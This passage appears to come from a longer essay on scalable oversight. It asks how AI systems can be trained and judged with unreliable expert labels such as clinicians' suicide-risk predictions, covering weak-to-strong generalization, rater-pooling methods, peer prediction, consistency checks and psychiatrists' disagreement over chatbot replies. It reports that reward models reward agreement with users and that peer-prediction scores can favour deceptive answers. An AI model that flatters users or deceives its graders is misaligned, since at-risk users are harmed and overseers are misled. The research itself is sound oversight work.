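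A positive average can hide problems in particular kinds of case. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with automatic checks that let some faulty answers through. The models' overall performance stayed within a margin the researchers had set in advance. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to answers with real bugs, which were concentrated in tasks the researchers could have identified beforehand. Clinicians' J probably also varies between groups of patients. In the 1993 study of violence, their predictions for women were no better than chance, so a model trained on them would have learned little about which women would become violent.

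The optimistic result also assumes that clinicians' errors are random, but clinicians go by what they can see and hear. If they tend to underestimate the risk of calm patients, a model trained on their labels can learn that calmness means safety. Adding a million more such labels would only reinforce this association. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its own mathematical framework, that training on biased labels doesn't converge on the truth, however many labels there are.

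Software created the labels in several large public collections of chest X-rays by reading radiologists' written reports, and it handles negation badly. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives the example of a report that found nothing "to suggest pneumonia", which the software labelled as pneumonia. Two radiologists checked a sample of the labels in two of the collections and disagreed with a substantial number of them. A model trained on such labels can learn regular mistakes like this one, and if the test labels come from the same software, repeating those mistakes will raise its score.

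Chatbot raters also make consistent errors. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* notes that reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length and to agreement with the user, and too little to whether the answer is true. It attributes much of this to raters who can't judge the answers properly. Rewarding agreement is especially harmful when a user says that nobody would miss them. The paper proposes estimating how reliable each rater's feedback is and adjusting the training accordingly. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) similarly proposes modelling what raters wrongly believe about the AI's behaviour and using that to interpret their ratings. Both remedies require some knowledge of how the raters go wrong, which is hard to find out if nobody has the correct answers.

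### A model of the expert

A model can predict better than the expert it learned from, even if it is never given a correct answer. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). The paper begins with a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates each caller's risk over the telephone and only occasionally hears what happened to them. Goldberg asked whether anything could improve such a person's predictions if nobody collected the outcomes.

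To test his idea, Goldberg needed a task with known answers, so he used 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each patient seemed, using only the 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from a weighted sum of those scores, without using the diagnoses.

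Of the 29 formulas, 86 percent matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The improvement was small, with the typical correlation rising from 0.28 to 0.31. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the other cases, they still did better than the psychologists in 72 percent of the comparisons.

Goldberg's figures show where the improvement came from. The best possible weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.46 with the diagnoses. A typical psychologist's formula used somewhat different weights, and its results correlated 0.68 with the best sum's. Multiplying the two gives 0.31, the formula's accuracy. The psychologists applied their own formulas inconsistently, because people get tired, bored and distracted. Their ratings correlated only 0.77 with their formulas' predictions, which lowers 0.31 to 0.24. They gained back about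 0.04 from sound judgements that a weighted sum can't express, reaching 0.28.

The formula removed the typical psychologist's inconsistency, which had lowered accuracy by a net 0.03, but kept the wrong weights, which lowered it by 0.15. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about what a piece of information means, a model of those judges will reproduce it.

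The expert's exact weights may not be worth copying. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed situations in which formulas with random weights outperformed both human judges and models of those judges. Each weight only needed the right sign, so that a risk factor raised the predicted risk and a protective factor lowered it. This suggests models of experts succeed mostly because they are consistent. But someone still has to know the right signs, and an expert who believes that calmness means safety has one of them backwards.

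A reward model does the same job as Goldberg's formulas on a much larger scale. It leaves out the raters' random mistakes, so it may well be more accurate than any one of them. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removed these mistakes, and at 0.35 the average did better than the typical formula. Neither method corrects a mistaken belief that the experts share.

### Strong models trained on weak labels

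Goldberg fitted his formulas only to the psychologists' ratings. A large language model has already been trained on vast amounts of text before it sees any labels, and it may be better at the task than the people who label it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study at OpenAI, tested whether such a model can become more accurate than its labelers. A small model stood in for the human expert. The researchers trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then took the gap between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the larger model would have reached with correct labels, and measured how much of it the larger model had closed.

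The larger model nearly always beat its teacher. The largest models often closed more than half of the gap on 22 sets of language questions, but only about a tenth of it when trained as reward models for ChatGPT. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's mistakes, even before finishing one pass through the data.

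Burns and colleagues also compared random and regular mistakes directly, using sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random, but hardly improved on its teacher when it could easily predict them. In the most extreme version, each question came with a sentence that stated the teacher's answer, and the student closed almost none of the gap.

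That last result is a bad sign for training on clinicians' verdicts. The researchers warn that future models will probably be much better at imitating people than their student models were at imitating small models. A language model that has read thousands of textbooks and case notes can probably tell what a clinician would say, so it could learn to predict the clinician's verdict instead of the patient's outcome.

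Recent experiments have come much closer to matching the results of training on correct labels, mostly by choosing which weak labels to use. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate, from a weak model's internal activity, whether each of the model's answers was right. They kept only the answers the network rated most likely to be right. One weak model got 53 percent of multiple-choice questions right. A larger model scored 87.1 percent after training on the answers kept from that weak model, and 87.0 percent after training on correct labels.

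However, about 98 percent of the answers that survived the filter with the same teacher were correct, so the student learned from few bad labels. The student also scored 79 percent before this training, so it had relatively little left to learn. The researchers needed similar questions with known answers to train the filter, and it worked less well on a different kind of task.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) filtered labels by the weak model's confidence. A larger model trained on the 30 percent of labels with the highest confidence scored 72.3 on harmlessness, against 66.2 for one trained on human labels. This filter helps only if the labeller is right more often when it is confident. Kahneman felt certain about his officer candidates and was wrong, so the same filter might do little for human experts. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective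 Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some weak labels did more harm than good. They trained the strong model on its own answers to the questions it could probably answer, and used weak labels only for the rest.

In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the AI company Anthropic reports that two human researchers spent seven days on the problem with a pair of small models and closed 23 percent of the gap. A team of Claude agents then closed 97 percent in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents could repeatedly check their ideas against an evaluation server, and Anthropic describes the problem as one whose outcomes can be graded. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared when the company tried the method on a production model.

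Few of the labels in these experiments were as poor as clinicians' predictions of self-harm. The worst labels in the 2023 work came close. Burns and colleagues mention labels that were 60 percent accurate on questions where guessing gives 50 percent, while the pooled clinicians would get 58 percent on a balanced test. The 2026 teachers did much better than chance. The multiple-choice teachers got 43 and 53 percent on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25 percent. One mathematics teacher solved fewer than 5 percent of the problems in a difficult competition, but the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess is right about once in a thousand tries.

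| Labeller | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled clinicians, balanced test | 58% | 50% |
| Worst labels mentioned by Burns and colleagues | About 60% | 50% |
| Multiple-choice teachers, Uzunoğlu and colleagues | 43% and 53% | About 25% |
| Mathematics teacher, Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Under 5% | About 0.1% |

The students could also do much of the task before training on the weak labels, which mainly brought out that ability. This could work for judging chatbot replies, since a language model has read a great deal about how to talk to someone in distress. But nobody has shown that a language model has a hidden ability to tell who will attempt suicide, and if it doesn't, labels can't bring one out. Even where the ability exists, weak labels can suppress it. In the 2023 chess experiments, some students with very weak teachers played worse than the same model without extra training.

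The experts' accuracy alone wouldn't settle whether to train a model on their labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves, for a simple class of models, that the value of the labels depends on which of the teachers' mistakes the student can learn, where the experts are the teachers and the model is the student. It constructs two situations in which the teachers have the same average error, but the student's error is twice as large in one as in the other. It also proves that a developer can't reliably determine which situation applies from unlabelled data, however much there is. The developer would also need some correctly labelled cases, though possibly only a few. For suicide risk, those labels would have to be based on outcomes.

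## Pooling weak judgements and checking answers without a key

A developer who doesn't trust one expert's label can ask more experts. The classic argument for this, now called the jury theorem, was made by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. Suppose every member of a group has the same chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, this chance is above one half, and the members make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows. For example, if each judge is right 58 percent of the time, which is little better than chance, the majority of 101 judges would be right about 95 percent of the time.

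The pooled clinicians in the self-harm studies would also get 58 percent on a balanced test, but the theorem doesn't apply to them, because it requires each judge to be right more than half the time on every kind of case. Their sensitivity was 31 percent, so if 101 of them assessed a patient who was going to self-harm, only about 31 would flag the patient. A majority vote would therefore flag almost nobody, which would lower their accuracy on the balanced test from 58 to 50 percent.

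In theory, a lower cut-off solves this problem. Only about 15 of the 101 would flag a patient who wasn't going to self-harm, so a rule that flagged anyone with at least 23 votes would correctly classify roughly 97 percent of the patients in each group.

A group of 101 clinicians is very unlikely to foresee self-harm that well. The calculation treats their mistakes as independent, but they all assess the same patient. If he hides his plans, they are all likely to make the same mistake.

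### Judges who make the same mistakes

The correlation between two judges' mistakes, r, is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the judges always make the same ones. When every pair of judges has the same correlation, the votes of n judges carry roughly as much information as those of this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between judges is r, a pool of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent judges. At a correlation of 0.2 the limit is five, and the majority of five independent judges who are each right 58 percent of the time is right only about 65 percent of the time.

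| Judges | Accuracy of the majority if mistakes are independent | Equivalent number of independent judges at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 1 |
| 5 | 65% | 2.8 |
| 9 | 69% | 3.5 |
| 25 | 79% | 4.3 |
| 101 | 95% | 4.8 |

A correlation of 0.2 between judges' errors is easy to overlook because it changes how often they are both wrong only slightly. Two judges of this quality are both wrong on 17.6 percent of cases if their errors are independent, and on 22.5 percent with the correlation.

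Goldberg's 29 psychologists, who all worked from the same questionnaire scores, made errors that overlapped much more. The average of their ratings correlated 0.35 with the true diagnoses, but would have correlated about 0.84 if their errors had been independent.

Language models that act as judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of pooling their votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' mistakes was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, no better than the best single model, whereas independent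 judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes had been independent.

Some of those shared mistakes may be defensible readings, since people disagreed on many of the questions. But the nine votes were also worth only about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two AI answers.

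Choosing judges from different developers gives limited protection against shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, and read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family, at 0.26 against 0.36. But both models in the mixed pairs accepted 8.9 percent of the false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the activity, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. The number of mistakes two judges share also depends on how many each makes, so a more accurate judge can be a better choice than a more different one.

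### Estimating error rates from agreement

A simple vote counts good and bad raters equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is from the raters' answers alone, with no answer key.

A small example shows how this is possible. Three raters answer the same yes-or-no questions, make their mistakes independently, and are equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. If two of them are right with probabilities a and b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives:

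2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, and their agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Say the first and second raters agree on 74 percent of questions, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. If all three are better than chance, the only solution is accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent, respectively.

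The full method estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity separately. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it in two steps. The first uses the current estimates of the raters' error rates to calculate how likely each possible answer is for each case. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. Both steps repeat until the estimates stabilize. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), three raters are enough if each one's answers carry some information and their errors are independent given the true answer.

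When those conditions hold, Dawid–Skene works well. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters whose error rates depended on the true answer. With three raters per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1 percent of the true labels, compared with 79.4 percent for majority voting. The method could also learn to give extra weight to flags from clinicians who rarely flag anyone, so no one would need to specify the 23-vote cut-off.

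But the method cannot distinguish a shared mistake from the truth. Three clinicians who all treat a calm manner as a sign of safety might therefore agree with one another on 90 percent of patients. The equations above would then put each clinician's accuracy at about 95 percent, even if the true figure were 58 percent. A fourth clinician who ignored calmness and judged better would often disagree with the others, so the method would give that clinician a low accuracy estimate.

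The failure also shows up in practice. On Kohli's panel of nine models, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers. Dawid–Skene also assumes that each case has one true answer, which may not hold when clinicians disagree about what makes a chatbot reply good.

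### Labels that rule answers out

Experts who can't name the right answer can sometimes still reject a wrong one. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) uses such rejections to score an AI on multiple-choice questions.

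Each answer option falls within one specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks an option at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is the answer. A "yes" gives the developer an ordinary label, while a "no" only rules that option out.

The developer then checks how often the AI chose an option that a specialist had ruled out. An AI that picks the right answer never does this. If there are K options and the AI picks a wrong one, there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that it is the one the specialist ruled out. So if q is the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out option:

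accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 90 percent of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent.

Each of these labels carries less information than an ordinary one, and in this example it takes about 3.9 of them to match the precision of one ordinary label. More are needed when there are more options or when the AI is wrong more often. In one of the researchers' tests, a model sorted company reports into 16 industries and was right only about a fifth of the time. Matching one ordinary label there would take about 70 rejections.

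On medical exam questions, Yin and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy at 90.6 percent from rejections alone, compared with 92.7 percent using the full answer key. They also used rejections to guide an automatic search for ways to combine calls to a language model. The systems it found beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

However, no specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the rejections from known answers, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies their effect. If 5 percent of the ruled-out options were the right answers, a perfect AI would appear only 85 percent accurate on questions with four options.

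The method could suit a question such as what is causing a patient's confusion, where specialists in different fields can each rule out some causes. It can't help predict whether a patient will attempt suicide. That question has only two possible answers, so anyone who could rule one out would already know the correct one, and no specialist has the missing information.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

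Peer prediction is meant to identify the better-informed answers without anyone grading them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (presented at ICLR 2026).

Qiu and colleagues' slides introduce the idea with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people divide 3 by 1 and answer three, but the correct answer is four, because travelling around a circle adds one more turn. Someone who knows this can also guess that most other people will answer three, while someone who answers three is unlikely to guess that anyone will answer four. So a person who doesn't know the solution could still work out who is better informed by asking people to predict one another's answers.

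This simple version fails if people lie about their own answers. The version for language models therefore asks each participant only for an answer and leaves the predicting to another model, which can be much weaker. The scoring takes three steps:

1. The predictor estimates how likely it is that participant B would give the answer B actually gave.
2. It reads participant A's answer and makes the estimate again.
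3. A earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

If A's answer raises the predictor's estimate from 20 to 40 percent, A earns log 2, or about 0.69. If the answer is misleading and lowers the estimate, A loses points. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward on average. The researchers also prove an approximate version for large groups whose beliefs vary within limits, since people and models don't all start with the same beliefs.

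In the main experiment, training a language model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy. The predictor used for the scores had only 135 million parameters, but its scores worked better for training than direct grades from a model with 7 billion parameters.

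The method was much less reliable in some other conditions. The correlation between scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In one test with four participants, the scores favoured deceptive answers when at least two participants were deceptive, though a smaller predictor performed better. The proofs don't cover participants who coordinate their lies.

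For suicide risk, sincere error is a bigger difficulty than dishonesty. A clinician who sincerely believes that calm patients are safe will give an honest but mistaken answer. If colleagues share the belief, the answer also helps predict theirs, so it scores well. A clinician who notices a warning sign that everyone else has missed may score nothing for reporting it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest large, diverse groups, so that nobody can be sure of being the only one who knows something, but they don't regard this as a full solution.

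### Answers that can't all be true

When a model's answers contradict one another, at least one must be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this to test models on questions with no answer key. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants, then asked again with changes to each criminal record. In 78 cases the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. A reviewer can tell that the model made a mistake in these cases without knowing the right bail decision, but can't tell from the contradiction alone which of the two decisions was wrong.

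Suicide risk estimates allow similar checks. If a model estimates a patient's risk of an attempt at 5 percent within 30 days and 3 percent within 90 days, the estimates are inconsistent, because the longer period includes the shorter one. A developer can run this check immediately instead of waiting three months for the outcome.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) examined whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. It used ten kinds of check and treated each model's probabilities as betting odds. For example, a forecaster who gives two rival candidates a 60 percent chance each would lose money to anyone who bet against both. The size of the guaranteed loss measures the inconsistency.

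The researchers compared this measure with the models' errors on questions that had since been settled. The most informative check was whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equalled the chance of both. Inconsistency on this check correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. But for the simplest check, whether the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100 percent, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

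Consistency and accuracy are probably linked in part because better models do better on both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably more accurate. They also point out that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question passes several of the checks. A suicide risk tool that gave every patient the same estimates could also pass the time check.

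Contradictions can also expose some mistakes that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and a developer can count such cases without knowing arithmetic. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and look like agreement on the truth. The check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It can catch fewer errors when models rarely contradict themselves, so it may be least useful for the models a developer would most like to rely on.

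### How far a few true labels go

A developer with a small number of true labels can combine them with a large number of easily obtained labels from a weak judge, which may be another AI or a person. The developer first uses the judge's labels to score the model on many cases, then measures how far the judge's scores are off on average in the cases with true labels, and corrects the overall result by that amount. This removes the judge's bias, but the correction is only as precise as the small set of true labels allows.

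Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, adding even unlimited judgements to the true labels helps no more than doubling the number of true labels. With 200 true labels and the judge, the developer would learn no more about the model's accuracy than from 400 true labels alone.

The limit depends on c, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. No unbiased method can multiply the value of the true labels by more than 1/(1 − c²). If the judge is no more accurate than the model, c² is at most one half, so the value can at most double. Dorner and colleagues also tested AI judges on two popular benchmarks and found that the possible gain was often well below double. It exceeded double only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

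The proof covers right-or-wrong scoring and true labels for a random sample of cases. A judge can do better when judging is much easier than the task itself, as with checking a finished sudoku. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises from two to four. The result also applies to human judges, including crowdworkers and, by the same logic, clinicians.

Clinicians' predictions of self-harm fall far short of that ceiling. Suppose their labels are right 58 percent of the time on every kind of case, and a developer uses them to evaluate a model that is right 80 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, c² is about 0.017, so adding unlimited clinicians' labels to 200 true outcomes would be only as informative as having about 203 true outcomes. A developer who already knew the clinicians' exact error rates, and knew that their mistakes were independent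 of the model's, could correct for those mistakes and learn much more from the labels. Without that knowledge, the developer would learn more by following up four more patients than from any number of clinicians' labels.

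## When experts disagree about what a good AI response is

When a psychiatrist rates a chatbot's reply as too cold, no later event will prove the rating right or wrong. Developers still use such ratings as correct answers, which makes sense only if another psychiatrist would have given much the same rating.

Jafari and colleagues tested whether three psychiatrists would agree on how good AI responses were. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis. The messages varied in how severe the symptoms were and in whether the user described them bluntly or only hinted at them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages, which gave 360 answers. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the rating scales and practising on other examples. Then each scored every answer alone from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight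 factors, without knowing which model had written it.

| Factor | ICC | Average score, rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
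| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The ICC, which measures how much the raters agree, was poor for every factor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores gives a more reliable result, but even the averages had ICCs of only 0.223 to 0.556.

The three psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on ADHD. A typical score differed from their average by 0.598 points for answers about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing*, Kiana Jafari says the problem is worst when users are suicidal or might harm themselves. That is nearly right, but the psychiatrists disagreed just as much about answers on hallucinations (0.602). The gap between suicide and ADHD is also only about a seventh of a point,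 and with 36 answers in each group, it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.26. Part of it may come from the scale. If nearly all the ADHD answers were harmless, most of their harm scores would be at or near 5, leaving little room for disagreement.

### A 2 for nearly everything

The "boundaries" factor covers how clearly an answer explains what a chatbot can't do and when the user needs a professional. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, or 92 percent. Rater A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A scored 4.

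C explained the low scores in an interview afterwards. C gave an answer a high score only if it expressly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised at how few did. C thought the reminder essential because a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or who they could turn to. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy.

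The rating scale allowed both readings. It defined a 4 as "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted", and a 2 as an answer with no disclaimer that oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. An answer that refers the user to a doctor without saying it comes from an AI fits neither description. A apparently gave credit for the referral, while C marked the answer down for the missing disclaimer.

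A and C disagree about whether a chatbot should keep reminding people what it is, so Jafari and colleagues are partly right to treat this as a conflict of values that no better scale could remove. But if A and C had rated separately whether each answer said it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional help, they would probably have agreed about nearly every answer. They would still have disagreed about whether to require the reminder, which is a policy question that a developer can't settle by collecting more ratings.

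The interviews also help explain the other scores. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone and was lenient with those that couldn't, so A's scores were the highest, averaging 4.19. B (3.76) cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a person who gets a safe but cold answer may close the chat and never try again. C (3.64) wanted answers to suit the user's culture and stage of development, and found that most didn't.

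The harm scores fit the paper's account less well. On the published scale, a 5 means an answer has no foreseeable harm, so C, who gave high scores, saw the least danger and B saw the most. Jafari and colleagues instead take C's high scores as a sign that C saw the most danger. C seems to have found the answers mostly harmless but still not good enough, which is a coherent view but different from the one they attribute to C.

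Averaging the psychiatrists' scores can produce a judgment that none of them holds. If A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which on this scale means the answer has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive.

When a reward model is trained on the average scores, A and B mostly decide which answers rank higher, so the average isn't a compromise among the three. The model has to learn which answers are better than others, and C gave almost every answer a 2. C's strictness lowers nearly every average by a similar amount, so C's opinion affects the ranking mainly through the 28 answers that C scored differently. Hiring more psychiatrists wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the result would depend on how many of them thought like A and how many like C.

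### How much three raters can prove

The study has only one psychiatrist with each outlook. C may give low scores because of an interest in culture, or may just happen to be a strict marker. Researchers would need several psychiatrists with each outlook to tell which. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States. They also explained their scores only after giving them, and people tend to justify what they have already done.

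Some of the disagreement may also have nothing to do with values. B pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving the answer, and that two raters may imagine different people. The psychiatrists in the study rated single answers to single messages, so they had very little information about the user. Telling them more might have brought their scores closer together.

Nobody rated the same answer twice, either. If two scores from A for the same answer would have differed as much as A's and B's scores do, much of the disagreement is individual raters' inconsistency. This can't explain C's 332 twos, but it could explain much of the remaining disagreement.

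The answers themselves may also have been too similar. For each factor, the ICC is:

ICC = V / (V + D)

V is the variance from real differences between answers, and D is the variance from the raters. If all the answers are about equally good, V is small and the ICC is low, even if the raters differ only a little. The study had no deliberately bad answers, and most of the average scores in the table are between 3.5 and 4.8.

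If the answers had varied twice as widely in quality, making V four times as large, and D had stayed the same, the ICC for active listening would have risen from 0.295 to 0.63, which counts as good, and the ICC for severity of harm from 0.186 to 0.48, which is fair. For boundaries it would have risen only from 0.087 to 0.28. So a lack of variety among the answers could account for much of the poor reliability on some factors, but the disagreement about boundaries is too large to explain that way.

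This is of limited help to a developer choosing between two versions of a decent chatbot, who is also comparing similar answers. The low ICCs suggest that a single psychiatrist's scores won't help much in telling which version is better. The same psychiatrists might still agree well on which answers are terrible.

The version of the ICC in the study also counts differences in strictness as disagreement. If two raters put all the answers in the same order but one always scores a point lower, their ICC falls. A developer could correct for this by subtracting each rater's average, but that wouldn't help with boundaries, where C's scores hardly vary.

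Jafari and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For boundaries it was −0.203. A negative value can mean that the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders, but it can also arise because they used different parts of the scale. Pairs drawn at random from all the scores would often match one of C's 2s with another, whereas comparing scores for the same answer matches C's 2 with A's 4.

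### Studies in which experts agreed more

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much better agreement on a similar task. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and guided the user to human care. The clinicians' alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in 75 percent of cases.

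The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, which determined the ratings. The form also fixed in advance the answer to the question A and C had disagreed about. A chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI is rated "suboptimal" with low potential for harm, whether the clinician thinks the reminder is essential or pointless.

The figure is also high for other reasons. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. They trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. When two clinicians did disagree, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. A single item on the form can move a rating that far.

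An AI judge using the same form had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority verdict. A majority vote removes individual quirks and is easier to agree with, so this figure doesn't show that the AI is more reliable than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues counted the AI as one more rater alongside the individual clinicians, the alpha was 0.76.

Detailed criteria don't always produce such close agreement. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers, using 22 safety criteria that clinicians had reviewed in 11 rounds. After two calibration sessions, three clinicians still reached an alpha of only 0.55. Mock and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to different values and priorities, and cite Jafari's study. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians from the research team rated 94 items,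 with a kappa of 0.59 on crisis resources and 0.50 on referrals. Agreement was lowest in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), where eight experts chose between replies based on different principles of therapy and their preferences agreed barely more than chance would predict.

Experts may agree more easily on how much danger a user is in than on how the AI should reply. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three clinicians sorted users' posts into four levels of suicide risk and agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.94 to 0.96. But they rated only 20 posts, and the kappa used gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement was lower in a larger study, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), in which 50 clinicians judged how soon the people in 112 invented cases needed help, from routine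 care to immediate assessment. Two clinicians who judged the same case agreed 63 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.50.

Developers' own figures are harder to interpret because the agreement expected by chance depends on how many of the replies were desirable. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half the replies were desirable, chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, and the midpoint of OpenAI's range, 74 percent, would correspond to a kappa of about 0.48. If 80 percent were desirable, chance would produce 68 percent agreement, and the kappa would be only about 0.19.

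Even very high agreement between experts may mean little. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three experts rated 267 replies from a model trained to give good ones, and they agreed 96 percent of the time on whether a reply was adequate. Two people who each approved 98 percent of the replies at random would also agree 96 percent of the time. A shortage of bad answers raises raw agreement and lowers the intraclass correlation (ICC), so the same experts could appear to agree closely or hardly at all, depending on which number a developer publishes.

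### Turning experts' reasoning into rules

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious case for expert ratings, based on AI answers about political news. Senior experts explained how they would judge particular answers, and a small team at the authors' company, Forum AI, turned the explanations into written rules. Other experts then applied the rules, and the team rewrote any rule that these experts kept disagreeing about. A senior expert settled the remaining disputes, and a larger group decided the most difficult ones, by majority vote if necessary.

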